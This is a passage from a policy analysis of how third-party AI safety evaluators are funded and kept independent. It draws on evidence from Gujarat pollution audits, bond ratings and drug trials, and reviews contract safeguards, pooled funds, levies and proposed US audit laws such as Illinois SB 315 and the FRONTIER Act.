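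Pooled funds would have to disclose how much of their money comes from people with large AI holdings. Otherwise an evaluator can truthfully name a fund as its donor without telling readers that the money came from Anthropic shares. The fund could publish this as a percentage, without naming any employee who wanted to give privately.

It is unclear which nonprofit holds the Moskovitz stake in Anthropic, how many shares it holds, and whether it plans to sell them. The nonprofit may become identifiable now that Anthropic is publicly traded, because Good Ventures' tax filing names its public stocks but groups its private investments under general headings. If Good Ventures owns the shares at the end of a year, its filing for that year should list them. Such filings usually appear many months later, so a reader in 2027 may learn only what the foundation owned in 2026.

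## Evidence on whether the payer changes the findings

Readers can learn from disclosure who paid an evaluator, but not whether the money changed the findings. Researchers have tried to measure this effect in other fields, and the best evidence comes from pollution audits, credit ratings and drug trials.

Funding can affect findings in several ways, which need different remedies. An evaluator might report a false result, which another team could expose by repeating the test. It might report its results accurately but summarise them too favourably, which a careful reader could notice if the results were public. Or it might ask only questions that are unlikely to embarrass the sponsor. Repeating the tests wouldn't reveal this problem because the answers would be correct, so someone else would have to choose the questions.

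### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

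Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a replacement for this system because the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the existing one produced unreliable information. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. In a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same researchers add that many of the most reputable auditors had scaled back or closed their audit businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

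The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half in the new system and left the rest in the old one. Under the new system, each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced *back-checks*, repeating a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

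Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of audits there had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. For particles in the air, 73% of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

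Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in 2010, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the same firm's behaviour in each. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. More honest firms joining the new system therefore can't explain the whole improvement.

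Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the old system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system increase the estimate, and capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

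### Why nobody can say which change worked

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. They also expected some of the changes to be useless alone, for the reasons in the table.

| Change | Purpose | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The plant cannot choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one | A fee below the cost of the work still leaves the auditor unable to do it properly |
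| Fixed fee from a central pool | Pay covers the work and does not depend on the result | A plant that still chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one, or pay it secretly |
| Back-checks | The regulator can discover false readings | An auditor who needs plants to hire it again still gains from being lenient |
| Pay for accuracy | Honest reports earn more | Nobody can measure accuracy without back-checks |

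There is some evidence on the effects of individual parts of the new system. Pollution readings under it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so another change at that time might explain the jump. Recent back-checks also seemed to make auditors more accurate at their old-system plants, perhaps because they realised that somebody might check those too.

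The higher fee alone is an unlikely explanation. Auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per plant under the new system, but doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring anything. An auditor who only wanted the extra money could have taken the higher fee and continued to invent readings.

A parallel experiment increased government inspections at some plants from two to four a year. In the preliminary results, inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. More scrutiny may therefore achieve little if penalties remain unlikely.

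The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are paid and selected, together with checks on their work, can change whether they report false results. It cannot isolate the effect of who pays. It also covered one state and two years, and roughly 30% of plants in both systems did not submit an audit in a given year.

### Bond ratings after the issuer began to pay

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging bond issuers instead. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to separate the effect of the payer from changes in the economy.

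"Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings? Historical Evidence" compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bond quality could not explain the change, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

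S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, meaning those likely to bring in higher fees or those of lower credit quality. In a summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues (2011) put the average increase at about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The increase saved issuers about 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. An investor looking at a single bond would probably not have noticed such a small effect.

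The higher ratings may still have been accurate, however, because S&P might have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same switches and found that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to investor-paid ones. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. Bonsall argues that the optimism found by Jiang and colleagues reflected private information that agencies get through their contracts with issuers.

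Both explanations could be partly right, since an issuer might tell a paid agency more and also expect kinder treatment from it. Bonsall's explanation fits the increase for weaker borrowers, because inside information may matter most when a company's prospects are uncertain. It doesn't explain as easily why ratings rose for bonds that brought the agency higher fees. The disagreement matters for AI because a close relationship with a company can also give an evaluator better information and put it under more pressure.

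More recent comparisons also don't show that one type of payer always leads to better ratings. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* compares three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, so something other than the payer must explain the difference between them.

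### Valuable clients and reputation

The temptation to be lenient should grow with the amount of business an organisation could lose. Jiang and colleagues' result for high-fee bonds fits this. Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings of the same companies. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

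A study covered by the Review of Finance found a similar pattern across types of debt. Agencies were most optimistic about whichever type earned them the most. In 2005, they earned 2.5 times as much from structured finance, which repackages loans into new securities, as from corporate bonds. By 2009, they earned more from corporate bonds. The researchers thought conflicts of interest were the most likely explanation, though they could not observe anyone deciding to please a client.

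A comparison within a single rating agency is perhaps stronger evidence. Griffin and Tang (2011), also cited by Duflo and colleagues, studied ratings of collateralised debt obligations at an agency where one team dealt with the business side and another monitored ratings internally. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore seems to have had the skill to produce better ratings than the ones it sold.

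Reputation can offset this pressure. According to Penn State, Bonsall and his co-authors later tested the accuracy of ratings of 537 companies from 2003 to 2015 and their usefulness to the market. They concluded that agencies behaved responsibly to protect their reputations. Bonsall presented the result as a reply to studies that portrayed issuer-paid agencies as optimistic and slow to downgrade.

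These findings are compatible. A large agency can lose one ordinary corporate client without much harm, but a reputation for inaccurate ratings would hurt it with everyone. Losing a client matters more when a few clients bring in a large part of the revenue. The studies of ratings mostly measure optimism or accuracy. These measures are close to the false results in Gujarat, but a rating is a forecast, so nobody can say for certain that a particular one was dishonest.

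### Company-funded drug trials

Medicine has far more studies of sponsorship than any other field discussed here. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers on drugs and medical devices, each of which compared company-sponsored studies with studies funded in other ways.

| Outcome | Risk ratio for company-sponsored studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
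|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harm | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independently funded studies had favourable results, about 64 of 100 company-sponsored ones would. The figure for harm is too uncertain to show a difference. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results on whether products work, low for conclusions and very low for harm.

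The last row of the table measures favourable framing. If the conclusions matched the results in 90 out of 100 independently funded studies, they would match in only about 75 out of 100 company-sponsored ones. A sponsor therefore may not need anyone to falsify data, because many readers look mainly at the conclusions, which can be more flattering than the results.

Poor methods do not seem to explain the bias. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks and better on blinding, meaning keeping people unaware of who received which treatment. Published results can still favour the sponsor when the trials pass these checks, for example because the company compared its drug with a weak alternative or did not publish a disappointing trial.

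Companies may also choose to sponsor trials of drugs that really are better. To account for this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that had different sponsors but tested the same combinations of antidepressants or antipsychotics. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. In HT World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials*, she said that removing this effect would roughly halve the difference in efficacy between the sponsored drug and the others in its trial.

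Oostrom found that publication bias was important in explaining the effect, and that differences in the trials' observable features did not explain it. Suppose a company ran four trials comparing its drug with an equally good one, and its drug did better in two of them by chance. If it published only those two, each result would be accurate, but a doctor reading them would wrongly conclude that the company's drug was better. Repeating the published trials' calculations would not reveal the problem, but registering each trial before it started might, because readers could then see that two were missing.

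OpenAI's right to approve some assessors' publications could distort the public record in the same way, even if every published result were correct.

### Company ties in social media and AI research

Research on social media is closer to AI safety because scientists often depend on the companies for data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The researchers searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft during the period the journal required them to disclose. Bak-Coleman also wrote the critique of AI evaluators' independence described earlier.

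The researchers found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but a tie was visible in the article itself for only 20%. Even among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. The measure is broad, since one tied author is enough to count the whole paper, and a past collaboration is enough to count the author. Only 21% of individual authors had a tie. But the public records probably missed many ties. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, only 14% of the years of company funding listed there also appeared in public data.

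The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of company support, measured in years of funding and collaboration. Authors with at least six papers in these journals almost always had company ties. Companies might help researchers become prominent or seek out those who already are, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The papers' subjects also differed, with ties unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. A company might well prefer scientists to study its users' mistakes instead of its design decisions. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not establish that funding caused the difference, or test whether tied authors reached more favourable findings on the same subject. Their study is therefore evidence about the choice of question but not about whether the results are false.

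Two of the authors disclosed small ties of their own. Google and Meta had paid for their accommodation at events, and Microsoft has funded their research centre. Even people who study the problem evidently find it hard to separate themselves completely from large technology companies.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that the industry's presence in AI research grew from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. Industry-funded papers had a higher citation impact and mostly cited other industry-funded papers. Companies may therefore affect which ideas receive attention, but citations don't measure whether a finding is accurate. Better computing and data might also make some industry-funded papers more useful to other researchers.

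Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) argue in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* that research on language technology depends on companies for data and computing, which leaves universities vulnerable. METR is in a similar position.

Disclosure can also be poor in AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article that called for AI policy to be based on science and evidence. Five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed commercial affiliations, including a vice-president at Meta and several company founders whom future regulation might affect. Their affiliations could have shaped the argument, or companies might employ people who already held these views. Without disclosure, readers could not consider either possibility.

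None of these studies measures whether a sponsor's money changes what an AI safety evaluator finds, and none compares paid evaluators with unpaid ones.

### How far the evidence applies to AI evaluators

The size of the effect in Gujarat is a poor basis for estimating the effect in AI evaluation. Plants there paid less for audits than the work cost, and hardly anyone trusted the results. AI evaluators have published findings that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid, so there is no reason to expect 29% of their results to be false. But it does seem relevant that the same audit firms behaved differently under two sets of rules. An evaluator that is honest on one project may be less candid on another where the pressure is stronger.

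Unlike large rating agencies, AI evaluators have very few possible clients. If METR lost access to OpenAI's models, only a handful of comparable companies would remain. In the renewal-pressure expression, this means an evaluator could replace much less of what it lost than a rating agency could. The reassuring findings about corporate bond ratings are therefore weaker evidence about AI evaluators than the findings about unusually valuable clients. However, credible evaluators are scarce, which gives them some bargaining power.

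Differences in access make the comparison with Gujarat even harder. The regulator there could, at least on paper, require a plant to use the auditor assigned to it, and could order a plant to close if it submitted no audit. Paying METR or Transluce from a central pool would not give them a right of access to OpenAI.

The lack of settled standards probably matters most in determining what kind of influence to expect. In Gujarat, the legal limit for one common measure of water pollution was 30 milligrams per litre, so a second team could take a sample and check whether the auditor had falsely reported a pass. No equivalent limit exists for deception by an AI model. An evaluator has to decide which situations to test, how many times to try, which tools to give the model and how much deception is worrying. Two honest teams could make different choices and reach different answers, so an outsider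 would struggle to tell a lenient evaluation from an ordinary disagreement.

A back-check could still catch an evaluator that invented its scores, if the company kept the same version of the model available, but it would not catch one that chose easy tests. The findings on drug trials and social media research are therefore probably more useful here than the rate of false reports in Gujarat. Sponsors seem more likely to affect an AI evaluation through its scope, its summary or a decision not to publish than by persuading anyone to falsify a number. OpenAI agreed to a narrower first assessment than METR proposed, although that does not show that it was trying to avoid a particular finding.

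Concern for their reputation could make AI evaluators stricter or more lenient, depending on who funds them. In Gujarat, auditors known for strictness lost business, whereas METR's donors presumably reward candour. This incentive to be candid would be weaker for an evaluator that got most of its income from AI companies. It also works only if donors can tell when an evaluator has been too lenient, which is difficult without agreed standards.

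An experiment could directly test whether the payer changes the findings. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the person commissioning a check secretly changes something and sees whether the checker reports it. Researchers could similarly plant a known fault in an AI model and ask several evaluators to examine it. They would randomly decide whether the model's developer or an unconnected fund pays each evaluator, and whether the developer also chooses who gets the next contract. They could then compare how often each group found the fault, how prominently it reported the fault and which other subjects it chose to study.

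Such an experiment would be imprecise because there are few evaluators, and taking part might make them behave better than usual. An ordinary comparison between existing evaluators would be even harder to interpret. For example, Anthropic pays Accenture and does not pay METR, but they also differ in staff, methods and business interests. If Accenture wrote a milder report, the payment would be only one of several possible reasons.

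## Arrangements that make company funding steadier or less binding

Nobody has compared safeguards experimentally, so evaluators and their sponsors have to choose them by working out which danger each one reduces. An evaluator may lose its income, soften its reports to get its funding renewed, or lose access to the models it studies, and a safeguard against one of these dangers can be useless against another.

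### Notice, advance payment and closing grants

The simplest safeguards are clauses in the funding contract that give the evaluator longer to adjust if the company withdraws. The company still provides the money and decides whether to renew. The imaginary evaluator from earlier spends $10 million a year, gets 60% of it from one company, holds $4 million in reserve and needs 12 months to replace the company's money. With three months' notice it would run $0.5 million short, but 12 months' notice would prevent the shortfall.

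Payment in advance can protect an evaluator less than a notice period would, depending on when the company leaves. If the company paid $6 million every January and left in February, the evaluator would have about 11 months of funding left. If the company left on 31 December without warning, the evaluator would have none. It would lose $6 million before finding a replacement and run $2 million short, which is worse than under monthly payments with three months' notice.

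A rolling advance avoids this. The company places $6 million with a third party, such as a trust, which pays the evaluator $500,000 a month. Every three months the company tops the balance up to $6 million. The balance never falls below nine months' funding, so if the company left just before a top-up, the evaluator would lose only $1.5 million, which its reserves could cover.

The third party should have no say over whether the evaluator has earned the money, because if it did, the company could freeze the payments by starting a dispute. The contract also has to stop the company from taking back the balance. Meta's irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board did this for money already paid in, but a rolling advance also needs a binding duty on the company to keep topping it up, with long notice before that duty ends.

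A closing grant is a final payment that the company promises at the outset to make if it stops funding the evaluator. Adding a grant of six months' funding to three months' notice would reduce the evaluator's loss from $4.5 million to $1.5 million. The evaluator usually still owes the company work during a notice period, but it could spend a closing grant on redundancy pay or on finishing a study. The payment has to be automatic, because if the company could read the final report before deciding whether to pay, the evaluator could also lose the grant by criticising the company. A bankrupt company might not pay, so this money is also safer with a third party.

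Staggered grants spread the risk over several end dates. Instead of one large grant, the company could make three, each worth $2 million a year for three years, with one ending every year. If it stopped renewing them without warning, the evaluator would lose $2 million in the first year and have 12 months to replace the rest. The drawback is that the evaluator would have to negotiate a renewal every year, although less money would depend on each decision.

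### A limit on one sponsor's share

An evaluator can cap any one sponsor's share of its income without asking the sponsor. Under a 20% cap, the company in the example could give no more than $2 million a year. If the company left with three months' notice, the evaluator would lose $1.5 million before replacing the money, and its reserves would fall to $2.5 million.

The table compares these terms. Its last column shows the expected cost of a critical report that lowers the chance of renewal by 20 percentage points, as in the earlier example.

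| Terms | Income lost before replacement | Reserves after the gap | Expected cost of a critical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% share, 3 months' notice | $4.5m | −$0.5m | $0.9m |
| 60% share, 12 months' notice | $0 | $4.0m | $0 |
| 60% share, paid each January; company leaves just before paying | $6.0m | −$2.0m | $1.2m |
| 60% share, rolling advance; company leaves at the worst moment | $1.5m | $2.5m | $0.3m |
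| 60% share, staggered grants, no notice | $2.0m | $2.0m | $0.4m |
| 60% share, 3 months' notice and a $3m closing grant | $1.5m | $2.5m | $0.3m |
| 20% share, 3 months' notice | $1.5m | $2.5m | $0.3m |

Several of the terms look equally good in the table only because its figures are for an evaluator that finds new money within a year. If the search failed, an evaluator that had lost a sponsor providing 20% of its funding would still have $8 million a year, while one that had lost a sponsor providing 60% would have to shrink to $4 million, however much notice it was given.

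The cap is also by far the hardest to adopt. To stay the same size, the evaluator would have to raise another $4 million a year from other sources. If it applied the cap without raising that money, its existing $4 million from elsewhere would have to make up 80% of its income. That would limit its total income to $5 million, with only $1 million from the company. The evaluator would have halved its budget to avoid a possible shortfall of $0.5 million. A director would do better to lower the cap gradually as new donors arrive.

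A cap on each sponsor's share of funding doesn't limit dependence on the AI industry as a whole. Five AI companies could each provide 20%, and if all of them left with three months' notice, the evaluator would be $3.5 million short. The cap also needs a rule about who counts as one sponsor. Transluce would exceed a 20% cap if it counted donations from Anthropic's employees as coming from one sponsor, but would easily comply if it counted each donor separately.

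### Rights to publish and to finish the work

Steady funding is little use to an evaluator that cannot publish. Epoch AI's trouble when it built FrontierMath came from a secrecy clause, not a shortage of money. A contract could instead give the company 30 days to correct errors and identify genuine secrets, after which the evaluator may publish whether or not the company has replied. The company could still protect its secrets, but it could not block a report by withholding approval.

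*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar in its proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies. A company could correct factual mistakes and respond to draft conclusions at fixed points, and the auditor would record the company's objections. Any remaining disagreement would go to arbitration or a similar process. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors can.

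That last rule makes refusing access more damaging to the company. At present, an evaluator may report that it could not see certain records, and readers have to guess what the gap means. If the evaluator had to count an unexplained gap against the company, hiding an embarrassing record might harm the company as much as showing it.

A notice clause could cover access as well as money. For example, a company might promise to let an evaluator finish any study it had started, unless an independent mediator agreed that security required ending it early. Brundage and colleagues want access agreements to state when a company may restrict or revoke access, and to provide for independent mediation of disputes. But none of these clauses would oblige a company to invite the evaluator back, so an evaluator hoping for another study would still be under pressure.

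### Endowments

An endowment is a sum that an organisation invests, spending only a small part each year. A company that endows an evaluator pays once, and the evaluator's trustees decide how to use the income. The evaluator's budget doesn't change if the company later withdraws its support.

If the imaginary evaluator spent 5% of an endowment each year, it would need $120 million to replace its $6 million annual company grant. A sponsor would have to pay 20 years of grants upfront, and few would give so much to an organisation they could not influence afterwards. At the same spending rate, the $71 million that donors recently committed to METR would let it spend about $3.6 million a year, roughly a quarter of its contributions in 2024.

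If an endowed evaluator's work became careless, its donors could not respond by ending their support, so somebody else would have to check its quality. The trustees would also need to sell any AI company shares they received, or the evaluator would still depend on the share price. Even with an endowment, the evaluator would still need a company's permission to study an unreleased model.

### Koivula and Tlaie's assessment fund

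In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, to which charities could also contribute. Each company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put top companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with the average fee that S&P 500 companies pay their auditors.

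The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so a company would not hire the people who assess it. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This separation is partly meant to ease competition-law concerns about rivals pooling their money. The fund would set entry requirements, such as good internal security and experience of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It would also keep a list of approved methods and update it as the technology changed.

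Koivula and Tlaie propose limiting how long an evaluator can work with the same company, as British rules do for the auditors of listed companies. Under their proposal, evaluators would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

Even a $10 million contribution to the fund could pay for several serious audits of a company each year. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit lasting a few weeks and relying heavily on the company's own statements would cost $300,000 to $600,000. One that took months and drew mainly on direct evidence might cost $1 million or more.

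But a company could leave the fund. If five companies each paid $30 million and one left after a bad report, the fund would still have $120 million. It could pay evaluators to study the company that had left, but they would have no access to its unreleased models. The threat of leaving could also influence the administrator. It would be hard to punish a company that retaliated, because the obvious sanction, expulsion, would free the company from having to pay or accept evaluators.

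The companies might also control the fund from the start. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. They cite that fund's original administrator, the Meridian Institute, as a precedent for independent management, but Meridian has since closed and the Forum has taken over managing the fund. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". If the Forum drafted the founding rules, it could let each company decide when an assessment was appropriate, or approve only methods the companies were already comfortable with.

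The payment formula also has a weakness because it relies on capital spending, which mainly measures what a company builds or buys, such as data centres. A company that rents most of its computing may record much of the cost as an ordinary expense, so it could train one of the most powerful models and still owe less than the firm that owns the data centre. Contributions would also fall whenever capital spending fell. A company that cut its capital spending from $100 billion to $50 billion would pay $25 million instead of $50 million, even if its models had become more dangerous.

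Some of these faults are easy to repair. The founding documents could limit companies to a minority of the votes and require them to give two years' notice before leaving and pay a year's contributions in advance. The administrator could assign evaluators at random from a qualified list, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution auditors. But as long as membership is voluntary, a company can refuse terms it dislikes.

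### A compulsory levy

A government could keep companies from withdrawing their funding by making contributions compulsory. Every company above a certain size would pay, and a regulator or an independent body would spend the money. A company could stop paying only by shrinking below the threshold or leaving the jurisdiction. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing.

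Lawmakers could base the levy on AI development spending instead of capital spending. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill discussed below, contains no levy but has a suitable definition. It covers money spent on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, whether a company records it as an expense or an investment. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05%, a company at the bill's highest threshold of $10 billion over three years would owe $5 million over that period, or about $1.7 million a year. That would pay for one of the longer audits, so a levy meant to support several evaluators would need a higher rate.

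A levy greatly reduces the power of any one company over an evaluator's income, but the evaluator would still want the regulator to renew its contract. Companies could also lobby the legislature to reduce the levy or spend it on something else. Even with funding, evaluators would be unable to study a company unless the same law gave them a right of access.

### What professional rules require

According to Brundage and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. They write that under the standard, payment should not depend on an evaluation's results, and that its independence requirements include rules against relying heavily on one client.

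If disclosure were the only requirement, the imaginary evaluator could keep its 60% sponsor as long as it told readers. Disclosure would help readers judge its reports but would not reduce the shortfall if the sponsor left. It might even increase the pressure if other donors saw the figure and decided that the company controlled the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues point out that the rule on payment doesn't stop an evaluator from suspecting that future work or access depends on a favourable finding.

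Their own proposals go further:

- Auditors would avoid depending on any one client for a material share of their revenue.
- Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would disclose theirs.
- People moving between an auditor and an AI company, in either direction, would observe a cooling-off period before working on the other side.
- Auditors would keep audits separate from other services, such as consulting.
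- Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

In other fields, the limit on revenue from one client is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator funded entirely by fees would need at least seven clients to stay within 15% and ten to stay within 10%. There are hardly that many leading AI companies, let alone that many willing to hire the same evaluator. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, and note that an auditor could also take clients outside frontier AI. Under a strict limit, specialist evaluators would probably have to keep raising money from charities or governments.

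Cooling-off periods are difficult for a similar reason. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. Many of those best able to examine a company's models used to work there, and some still own shares they cannot easily sell. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, the proposal would let a recent employee do a narrow technical task in a larger audit but not lead the audit.

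Brundage and colleagues discuss funding audits through insurers, business customers, a levy or a pool run by a regulator, instead of fees from the audited company. They recommend none of these outright, because there is little evidence on which works best, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. The two most demanding of their four levels of audit, neither of which is feasible yet, would require somebody other than the company to pay.

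Insurance is attractive because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has reason to want an accurate audit. An insurer can also refuse to cover a company that denies access to the insurer's auditor, but the company could then buy cover from a less demanding insurer or go without. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI could cause losses too large to insure easily, and that insurance would need the support of firm liability laws. Some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, so they may not be eager to pay for audits either.

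Contributors to the Brundage proposal include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain a great deal from a larger market for audits. These staff members' support for more auditing is therefore less impressive than their support for limits on their own income and careers.

### The Illinois audit law

A law can require every large AI company to hire an auditor, whereas professional rules apply only to people who accept them. Illinois passed such a law, SB 315, in 2026. The state's House approved it by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted in July that neither California nor New York required independent audits. Under those states' laws, a company has to describe how it uses outside assessors. Latham &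 Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out that the company writes this policy itself.

The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework, the published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The company chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor needs proven competence in the safety of advanced models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit fee is allowed as long as it does not depend on the results.

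These rules create steady demand for auditors as a group but not for any one of them. If six companies each bought a $1 million audit every year, auditors could together count on $6 million a year. But an auditor with two of these clients could lose half its audit income by displeasing one of them, since that company could legally hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

The ban on financial interests plainly covers an auditor that owns shares in the company it audits. It is less clear whether the ban would cover Accenture, which sells AI tools with Anthropic, or an evaluator that receives large gifts from a company's employees. A regulator or court may have to decide.

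The Illinois law gives auditors better protection over access. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the company must give its auditor reasonably necessary access. OpenAI could not withhold necessary records from its Illinois auditor after an awkward question, as it might with a voluntary assessor. But only the auditor under contract has this right, so an evaluator that the company did not hire would not gain it, and one that lost the contract would lose it.

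### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would license some of the auditors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the bill and introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill was still in committee in September, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

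Under the bill, a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. As in Illinois, neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other.

A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed *independent verification organisation*. This body would judge both whether the company's safety practices were good enough and whether the company had followed them. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it could see unredacted records at any time, and the company could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

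Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, says each company would hire a licensed verifier "of its choice". Every six months, the verifier would report to the company and a new Department of Commerce official at the same time. This should make it harder for the company to rewrite a finished report before the government sees it, though the company could still argue over a draft.

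The Department of Commerce would write the detailed rules on independence. Verifiers would have to report where their money came from and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the whole AI industry, not just of a single client. Since AI companies would hire the verifiers, the department would have to explain how a verifier with no other clients could pass. Strict rules would favour evaluators with charitable income, but the test would mean almost nothing if the rules were loose.

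King expects competition to improve the verifiers' work, since no company wants a slow or incompetent one. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, also favours competing verifiers whose licences the government can revoke. But a company may prefer a lenient verifier to a strict one, and competition would then reward leniency. The danger of losing its licence gives a verifier a reason to resist. If it cares only about income, and losing the licence would cost it everything, being lenient pays when:

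client's share of income × chance that strictness loses the client > chance that leniency loses the licence

A verifier might get 60% of its income from one company and see an even chance of losing that income by being strict. It would then gain from leniency unless being lenient carried more than a 30% risk of losing its licence. If the company provided 20% of its income, a risk above 10% would be enough to deter leniency. A licence is therefore a better safeguard when the verifier has several clients, and a cap on one client's share of income would make it more effective.

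The bill also gives verifiers a reason to put criticism in writing. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to carry unacceptable risk, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. Verifiers might therefore write very long reports that warn about everything, to protect themselves.

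The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, would report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent. But companies would continue to choose their own verifiers, so a company that disliked its verifier could presumably hire another licensed one.

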